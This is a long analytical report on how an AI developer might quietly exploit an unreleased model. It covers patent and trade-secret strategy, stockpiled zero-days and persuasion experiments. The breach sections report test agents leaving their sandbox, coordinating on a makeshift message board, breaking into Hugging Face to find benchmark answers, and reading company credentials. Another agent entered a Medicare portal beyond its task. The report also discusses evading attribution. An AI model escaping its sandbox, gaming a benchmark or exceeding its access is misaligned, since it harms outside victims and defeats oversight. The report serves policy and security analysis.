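The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on two inventions and listed his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The US patent office refused the applications, and the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), holding that an inventor must be a natural person. Jones Day (2022) noted that the European, British and Chinese patent offices took the same view, but that South Africa's had issued a patent naming DABUS in 2021.

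The ruling left open how much a person must do when AI helps. In February 2024 the USPTO told examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly to each claim, but it withdrew that test in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception. A person must have formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", and a general goal or research plan isn't enough. The office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors.

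The more a model does alone, the harder this test is to pass. Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026) contrasts an engineer who designs a device and uses AI to model its performance with someone who gives an AI a broad objective and adopts its answer. The engineer probably conceived the invention, but the other person may not have. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), which summarises an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, suggests that a very general prompt could still lead to a patent if a person then creatively selected from or tested the results.

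Patent applicants usually don't have to disclose AI's role in an invention. USPTO (2024) guidance on using AI in matters before the office contains no general duty to report AI tools, and Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) confirmed in October that there was still none. But applicants must disclose anything material to patentability, which could include evidence that an AI made the contributions credited to a named inventor. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, stresses that this duty arises from the information a person receives, not from using AI. A developer can therefore leave its model out of an application if its staff conceived the invention. If they didn't, and they know it, leaving the model out would breach the duty, and courts can refuse to enforce a patent obtained by deceiving the office.

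A patent usually faces its most serious test years later, when its owner sues a competitor. The competitor can demand prompts, logs and laboratory notebooks, then argue that no human conceived the invention. The USPTO's guidance doesn't bind the courts, and judges haven't yet ruled on its approach. According to 商傳媒, after *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, one claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent.

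Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should pay less for a patent when AI's contribution to the invention is uncertain. If a patent would be worth $500 million if it held up, and a buyer sees a 30% chance of losing it in court, the buyer should pay no more than $350 million. To get the full price, a developer would have to show buyers how its staff made the invention, probably under a confidentiality agreement, even if the public never heard of the model.

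### Patent or trade secret

Trade secrecy is the obvious alternative when no human clearly conceived the invention.

| | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 years from filing | Until others find it out |
| What the public learns | The invention, usually after 18 months | Nothing, if the owner keeps it secret |
| Stops people who find it independently | Yes | No |
| Needs a human inventor | Yes | No |

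For a developer with a short lead, the third row matters most. If its model finds a better industrial catalyst in January, a rival whose model has caught up may find the same catalyst in July and patent it. An invention that depends on a stronger model may stay secret only about as long as the lead lasts. Secrecy also fails for anything a chemist can buy and analyse, such as a pill. It works better for a process inside a factory or a cheaper way of running software.

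Anthropic gave away something of that second kind. Its paper *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal research model rewrote more than 30 open-source programs that predict and design biological molecules, making them about four times as fast on average in just under four weeks. If Anthropic had kept the code, it could have run roughly four times as many predictions as other laboratories on the same chips until someone else matched the work. By publishing the code, it got publicity and possibly goodwill among biologists.

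### Isomorphic Labs

A developer can make its connection to an invention less obvious by having another company own it. That company could be a subsidiary, which the developer controls, or a spinout, a new company built on the developer's technology or staff. Someone who looks up the patent may then see only the other company's name.

Public records can still help show who is behind a patent or company. Every US patent lists its human inventors, whose past employers are often easy to find. Patent buyers usually record the transfer with the USPTO, since otherwise a later buyer might have a better claim. British companies must generally name, on a public register, anyone who holds more than a quarter of their shares, but most US states don't publish shareholders' names.

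Alphabet, Google's parent company, openly spun Isomorphic Labs out of its AI laboratory DeepMind in 2021 to design drugs. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* describes two lines of business: research for drug companies, including Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, and its own drugs for cancer and immune disease. Isomorphic had 17 candidate molecules in development, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. The company has not publicly named any of them, and The Pharma Letter reports that no human has taken one.

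Isomorphic Labs advertises its capability and keeps its inventions quiet, whereas a secretive developer would do the reverse. In February 2026 it published benchmark results for its proprietary drug design engine, reporting more than double the accuracy of DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how drug-like molecules fit proteins. Nobody has independently replicated the results, according to The Pharma Letter. Outsiders can't use the engine, so they must judge it by the company's own figures and by whether drug companies keep signing contracts.

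Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion funding round on 17 November, which brought its total to $7.7 billion in 20 months, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). By comparison, Eli Lilly paid it $45 million upfront in 2024, with up to $1.7 billion more depending on results. Two days after announcing the round, Isomorphic Labs announced a research collaboration with another large drug company, MSD.

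### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

Anthropic formed a molecular biology group in the spring of 2026. Days before Anthropic announced its first discovery, Reuters reported that the company had quietly set up a laboratory, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Even a secretive developer needs premises, equipment and biologists to test what its model proposes, and journalists can find out about these.

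Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 to study further, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed the system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its function is still unknown, and Anthropic announced it before other scientists had reviewed the work.

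Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about the enzymes. He suspects that Anthropic trained later models on this material, but accepts that he can't be sure. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them. New York Times journalists reviewed records that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. The records support his account of what he told Claude, but they can't show what Anthropic did with that information.

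The dispute also affects who could own the discovery. Mestre once advised the company ReNegade Therapeutics, which filed for a patent in 2023 on enzymes that included the ones he had found, and named him as a co-inventor. Such a filing becomes prior art once it is public, so Anthropic probably couldn't patent the enzymes themselves. US courts also don't allow patents on genes as they occur in nature. Anthropic would need to claim something more, such as an engineered version of the system or its use in editing genes.

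The Copenhagen group's unpublished work wouldn't normally block such a patent. But nobody may patent an invention that they took from someone else, so a court might have to decide whether a model's idea came from a customer's conversation. A developer may also weaken its claim to an invention by publicizing how little humans contributed. Anthropic wrote that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", which a competitor's lawyers could quote as evidence that no human conceived the invention.

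### Mathematics from unreleased models

US patents don't cover theorems, because the law treats mathematics as an abstract idea. But a proof is a clear example of a result that a developer can share while hiding how it was found. If the proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, anyone can verify it without knowing anything about the model that found it.

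On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had worked on it for six weeks with an internal version of Claude, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The next day the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its main library, certified the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long and that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands it. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis but not the more general one that Alpöge also claims to have proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award him its $1 million prize.

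Alpöge cleared the announcement inside the company first. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying "there was a constraint to respect", but he didn't say what the constraint was. The proof came out in the week of Anthropic's stock market listing, though he rejected any cynical reading of the timing.

OpenAI's results have been checked less thoroughly. AFP's *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reported in November that OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids appeared correct to mathematicians, but that they had yet to vet it fully. On 6 October OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including solutions to more than 300 open questions. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

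Some physicists complain that OpenAI has shared other results more selectively. According to these second-hand accounts, a small group of theorists has kept AI-written proofs in particle physics for its own use and is seeking preferred access to several developers' models. Participants at an invitation-only workshop reportedly excluded people linked to the developers from some sessions, fearing that the companies would take their ideas and pursue them with stronger models. The accounts may be wrong in their details, but if scientists believe that a developer has much better models than they do, some will stop sharing ideas with it. Mestre has already begun moving his work from Claude to other companies' models.

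### Why the developers advertised

The Economist suggests three motives for developers to do science themselves: praise, profit and better models. Unsolved mathematical problems make good training material because a computer can check the answers, so some of OpenAI's papers may be by-products of training. But training doesn't explain why a developer would publish the solutions, since solving the problems improves the model either way.

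Praise and profit explain the publicity, because here too a developer that hid its model could lose investors and customers. Secrecy would also make it harder to recruit scientists, and the developer would lose free help from outsiders, such as the people who checked Alpöge's proof within a day. If another group published the same discovery before the developer filed for a patent, the developer could lose both the credit and the right to a patent.

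Keeping quiet would give the owner some time before competitors learned what was possible. That time is worth most for discoveries that are hard to find but easy to copy, and patents already protect many of those.

### How long the money takes

New drugs take years to earn money. A 2021 study by the US biotechnology trade group BIO found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from the first human trial to approval, and that only 7.9% of those that entered trials were approved. At that pace, a drug that entered trials at the end of 2026 would reach the market around the middle of 2037. Isomorphic has already delayed its first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*.

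If all 17 of Isomorphic's candidates reached human trials and each had an independent 7.9% chance of approval, the company could expect 1.3 approvals, with a 25% chance of none ($0.921^{17} \approx 0.25$). If better design doubled each drug's chance, the chance of no approvals would fall to about 5%. Better design wouldn't shorten the trials much, because doctors would still have to give people the drug and wait for the results.

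New materials can take just as long to reach the market. John Goodenough's group reported the cathode material behind the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1980, and Sony began selling those batteries in 1991. A developer can get money sooner by selling a candidate early or raising funds against its future value. Investors gave Isomorphic $7.7 billion before it had a product, but it had a famous parent and a public record. An unknown company with a few promising molecules and no explanation of how it found them would probably raise far less.

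### Would anyone notice a rush of patents?

Several companies track patent filings commercially. One of them, IFI CLAIMS, publishes an annual count of AI patents. In its 2026 report, the number of grants worldwide passed 100,000 for the first time (Esfandiari, 2026, *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*).

The USPTO receives roughly half a million applications a year, so 2,000 more from one developer would add only about 0.4%. They would be much easier to notice if one company owned them all, since few companies receive that many US patents in a year. Spreading them among subsidiaries would hide the total from a casual reader, but analysts routinely group patents by corporate parent where they can identify it.

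The human-inventor rule makes a rush of patent applications harder to hide, because each application needs at least one person who conceived the invention. A scientist named on 300 applications in unrelated fields in one year would attract attention and would struggle to convince a court that they had conceived them all. The developer would therefore need many inventors, each of whom would know something about where the ideas came from. But analysts would mostly not see the applications until 18 months after filing, by which time rivals would probably have caught up with the model.

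## Covert use of software flaws found by AI

An unreleased model can find zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Developers normally report the zero-days their models find so that the software's makers can repair them. A developer, or a few of its staff, could instead keep the flaws secret and use them to break into other organisations' computers. There is no public evidence that any AI developer has done this deliberately.

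For decades, spies and criminals have used zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. A developer with a strong unreleased model could find them faster, and with fewer people knowing about the plan. It might also find flaws that no public model can find, and those flaws would probably go unrepaired for longer.

### What an intruder could gain

The most obvious thing a developer could gain is a competitor's secrets. Chris Correa, an executive of the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team, repeatedly read the Houston Astros' private database of scouting reports and trade discussions. A federal judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison in 2016. An AI developer would gain more than Correa's team could by stealing a rival's training methods or model weights, which could lengthen its lead.

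Stolen information can also be used to make money in financial markets. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers stole unpublished press releases from newswires and passed them to traders, who, according to the SEC, made more than $100 million.

An intruder could use private messages to gain influence over officials, by learning what a regulator plans to do or by finding material for blackmail. The British newspaper *News of the World* intercepted the voicemail of royals, politicians and crime victims for years. Royal aides became suspicious in November 2005, when the paper printed details of Prince William's knee injury that few people knew. A court jailed the paper's royal editor and a private investigator in 2007, but the scale of the interception became public only in 2011. As with Ultra, acting on the information risked exposing its source, though most of the victims never connected the stories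 to their voicemail.

### Where the crime begins

In the United States, people can generally look for software flaws on their own computers legally, and no general law requires them to report what they find. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, forbids intentionally getting into a computer without permission. A first offence for commercial advantage can bring up to five years in prison. Stealing trade secrets carries up to ten years, and using stolen messages to threaten an official could add a charge of extortion. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime.

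The US act exempts authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, so a developer might help government customers do things that it could not legally do itself. Private companies have no such exemption, even when they hack back at an attacker. But the act punishes break-ins and not the possession of flaws, so a developer could build up a large stock of zero-days without violating the act.

### What the models can do

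In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that Anthropic held back from general sale. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, and estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

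A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could handle was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). Even on the 4.7-month trend, a model six months ahead could handle hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long ($2^{6/4.7}$).

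These simulations were easier than attacking a well-run company because they had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. But the model's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and a developer could let its own model use far more.

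### Project Glasswing

Anthropic disclosed this capability and shared it with selected defenders. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, a limited release that let organisations responsible for important software use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in that software. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* notes that Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

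Glasswing makes covert hacking harder, because nobody can exploit a flaw on a system whose owner has fixed it. It also left Anthropic to decide which organisations got help first.

Anthropic used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

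Repairs were much slower. Anthropic's public count for the same day, quoted in Openwall (2026), was 1,596 flaws reported to the projects and 97 repaired. Some of the volunteers who maintain the software had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Almost five months after the launch, Anthropic's public ledger still listed far more findings than repairs (26,153 against 202), according to Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He calculated that less than a tenth of the findings had reached the people who could repair them. Of the flaws that both had rated, software maintainers considered 51.3% serious and Claude 91.5%. Garrity works for a security firm that sells information about software flaws, but he took his figures from Anthropic's records, which he found inconsistent.

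At that point Anthropic knew of more than 23,000 possible flaws that it had not reported. It had a good reason for the delay, since people must check each finding before sending it to overworked volunteers, and many may be wrong or trivial. But outsiders cannot distinguish such a backlog from a deliberate stockpile, and anyone inside the company who could read the list would have a supply of zero-days without running the model.

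The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If he is right, an unreleased lead adds little to a developer's ability to exploit flaws covertly, because outsiders could find the same ones. But according to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the earlier Opus 4.6. That wasn't a controlled comparison, since the software and probably the effort differed. AISI's tests are better evidence of a gap between models, though they measure whole attacks more than the search for new flaws.

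### Breaches that nobody ordered

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of several outside organisations. The companies say no one told the models to attack these targets, but the incidents show how long an intrusion by a developer's model can go unnoticed.

| Breach | When it happened | Who noticed it | When the victim learned | When the public learned whose model it was |
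|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face | By 16 July | 21 July |
| Three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | 11 September | 23 September |

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, internal-only research model on a hacking benchmark, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents got out of their isolated test environment, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the benchmark's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An intruder trying to steal a company's secrets would want similar access.

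Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but said it didn't know which model the agent ran on. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged activity in OpenAI's systems on 19 July. Investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI says that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running on these tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another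 AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The outside review therefore didn't cover the missed warnings.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models reached three real organisations through an internet connection that Anthropic didn't know was open. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. In the worst case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

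Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed the intrusions, even though the earliest dated from April. The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and no zero-days. Poorly defended victims may therefore miss an intrusion by a model much weaker than the developer's best.

**The Medicare portal.** An internal OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending broke into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. It read files that were not public, but neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed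 the responsible agency through an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson said the models "took actions we did not intend", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. This is plausible, since AISI found that every model it tested sometimes took forbidden or out-of-scope actions to finish a hacking exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*.

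Insiders who had ordered a break-in would have no reason to search old records and tell the victim, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Without that disclosure, the Australian government might still not know that anyone had entered the portal. Hugging Face did notice its breach, but the agents there carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and no one was trying to hide them. Victims caught one breach and missed several, which is too small a sample to show how often a deliberate intrusion would succeed.

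The accidents also complicate future investigations. US hacking law requires intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had none. If investigators find a developer's agent in someone's network again, they will have to work out whether a person sent it there. They could look at what staff asked the model to do, what happened to the data, and how soon the developer told the victim. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

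### How long a secret flaw stays useful

A zero-day loses most of its value when someone else finds it and the software's maker fixes it. In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, which lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile.

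On those figures, flaws found during a six-month lead would usually outlast it by years. Ablon and Bogart suggest that rediscovery may be rare because software contains so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, or because the flaws are very hard to find. AI search could weaken both explanations, because it covers far more code and finds flaws that are harder to find.

Garrity's figures are the best direct evidence on whether this is happening. Maintainers had repaired 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. That is under 1% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, but 9% of the 202 flaws it marks as fixed. RAND's rate would give about 2.4% over five months, which lies between those two percentages, so the count is too rough to show whether the rate has changed. Garrity expects more of these cases as Anthropic's unreported findings age.

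A simple model shows how much difference faster searching could make. If a flaw has the same chance of becoming known each month and stays secret for an average of $L$ years, the chance that it is still secret after $t$ years is $e^{-t/L}$.

| Speed of discovery | Average life | Still secret after six months | Still secret after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in RAND's data | 6.9 years | 93% | 75% |
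| Three times as fast | 2.3 years | 80% | 42% |
| Ten times as fast | 0.69 years | 48% | 6% |

Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Others won't necessarily find any given flaw ten times sooner, since the partners were searching their own software with a model that few others had. Once rivals get similar models, though, the bottom row may be more accurate than the top one.

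Faster discovery would also give the owner of a secret flaw reason to use it sooner. In the earlier example from Axelrod and Iliev's model, stakes range from 1 to 6 and using the flaw nearly always exposes it. If flaws have the average life that RAND found, an unused flaw has an 87% chance of surviving a year, and the owner should wait for stakes of 4 or more. If discovery were ten times as fast, that chance would fall to about 23%, and the owner should use the flaw at once, even at the lowest stakes.

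The stock of flaws that only the developer's model can find would probably lose much of its value soon after the lead ended, though some flaws would remain usable for a while because owners are often slow to install fixes. Copied files and stolen model weights would hold their value longer.

### Tracing an intrusion to its source

Hugging Face detected the breach and quickly recognised that it was the work of an AI agent able to carry out a whole attack, but it couldn't identify who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still didn't know which model was behind them. If OpenAI had said nothing, everyone, including rivals and governments, would have learned that such attacks were possible, but OpenAI's role could have stayed hidden.

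The Medicare portal case differed in that the agency noticed nothing, so there was no attack to explain and no sign of what the model could do.

Defenders also had weaker tools than the intruder. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading US models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work and its staff switched to an open-weight model, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions. A developer that hid its best model would have a similar advantage over anyone investigating it.

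A single zero-day would be weak evidence of who used it. Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker can probably get an affordable one for almost any target. An attacker who used many unrelated flaws within a few weeks would be more unusual, because skilled people took a median of 22 days to build an exploit after finding a flaw, according to RAND's data. Suppose investigators start with a 1% chance that an AI developer's unreleased model was behind an intrusion. They then find ten new flaws in use in one month, which they judge 50 times as likely if such a model was involved. The chance rises to about 34%. If five developers had such models and were equally likely to be responsible, the chance for each would be about 7%. That might justify questions from a regulator but would never convince a court.

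Intelligence agencies could also be behind such a run of zero-days, because they collect them and have large staffs. So could a partner with early access to the model, or someone who had stolen it. Once open-weight models could find similar flaws, the list of suspects would be too long to be useful.

Overlap between the flaws an intruder used and a developer's earlier findings would be stronger evidence. If outsiders find only 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, they would independently find all of three particular flaws in about one in 5,400 cases ($0.057^3$). If an intruder's flaws kept matching one company's earlier discoveries, investigators would have reason to suspect that company. They would need a dated record of what its models had found, which Anthropic's public ledger doesn't provide because the company has updated it only in occasional batches. Matches would be weaker evidence as more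 groups searched with similar models.

The developer itself would hold the most complete evidence of a deliberate break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced unnoticed breaches by reviewing stored records of their agents' actions. The people who could order a break-in might also be able to delete those records or restrict who reads them. Even without such an order, OpenAI's agents in July read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

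## Persuading voters, officials and customers

A developer that wants a law changed can try to persuade the people who write laws, or the people who elect them. AI could help with four kinds of work:

- Mass persuasion: changing the opinions or votes of large numbers of people through advertisements, messages and chatbots.
- Persuading decision makers: changing the mind of a particular legislator, official or executive.
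- Lobbying work: drafting bills and briefings, analysing the law and choosing whom to approach.
- Shaping an assistant: influencing what a widely used chatbot tells its users.

Researchers have studied mass persuasion far more than the other three. Most of their experiments used models that anyone could buy, so a developer's opponents could get the same results. An unreleased model gives the developer an advantage only to the extent that it persuades people better than those models do.

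### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), later published in *Science*. Almost 77,000 adults in the UK chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

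On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points. Some changes made them more persuasive:

- Training a model with ten times as much computing added about 1.6 points.
- A newer version of GPT-4o beat an older version of the same size by 3.5 points. The two differed only in post-training, the further training that a developer gives a model after pretraining.
- Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence, and not just to be persuasive, added 2.3 points.
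- Adapting the arguments to the person added about 0.4 points.

A developer whose unreleased model is only larger than its rivals' would therefore gain little persuasive power. Better post-training could add more, but rivals can do some of it cheaply. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of the older GPT-4o.

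Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but those claims were often less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors are probably a side effect of making more claims.

Public models also seem to have become more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as human campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four newer models in an experiment with 12,988 people. The chatbots raised support by an average of 20 points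 for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition, and a human advocate's video raised it by 13.5 points.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best on that issue, with 22.4 points, and Grok 4 did worst, with 18.8. The 3.6-point gap between models on sale at the same time is a rough guide to what a developer's lead might add, but it isn't much bigger than its statistical uncertainty.

### AI against champion debaters

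*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or in competitions. The 6,923 participants chatted by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

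| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people from a survey site | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

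The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Public models already write faster than anyone can read, so a stronger model would need better arguments to be more persuasive. There is little evidence yet on how much better arguments would help.

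AI can also get people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The increase came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause, which suggests a campaign could use AI to mobilise supporters. Eight persuasion strategies raised signing by 16 to 24 points. Because the strategies differed so little, the researchers suspect the hard part is getting people to talk to an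 AI.

### From conversations to votes

Researchers paid people to take part in these experiments, but a campaign has to compete for voters' attention. In Wisconsin's 2026 state Supreme Court race, a group supporting Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text voters it considered undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, more than 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a company that sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (about 1%). Both figures come from the organisations that sent the texts, and neither measures whether anyone changed their vote.

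The effects of persuasion also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect became too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

In a real campaign, opponents can respond, which nobody did in the experiments. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's best estimate was that campaign contact has no effect on which candidate people choose in US general elections. Those field experiments all tested methods older than chatbots.

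An example shows how much is lost between reaching people and winning votes. Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages. In one of their experiments, a conversation had raised support for a policy by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained a month later. If 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, saw the advertisement and responded in the same way, the number of changed votes would be

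$$130{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{73}{8253} \times 0.13 \times \frac{5}{13} \approx 57{,}000.$$

This counts everyone who changes their mind about one policy as a changed vote, which is generous. Other assumptions give very different totals.

| Change to the example | Votes |
|---|---|
| None | 57,000 |
| The model is twice as persuasive | 115,000 |
| Only 1.9 points remain, as after five to ten months | 22,000 |
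| Opponents talk to the same people and move them 11 points the other way | 9,000 |
| The effect in real life is 14% of the effect in the experiment | 8,000 |

The researchers asked 12 experts how well an advertisement's effect in an experiment would carry over to real life, and the 14% is their median guess. The fourth row is the closest to a contest between an unreleased model and a good public one, because the developer keeps only its 2-point advantage.

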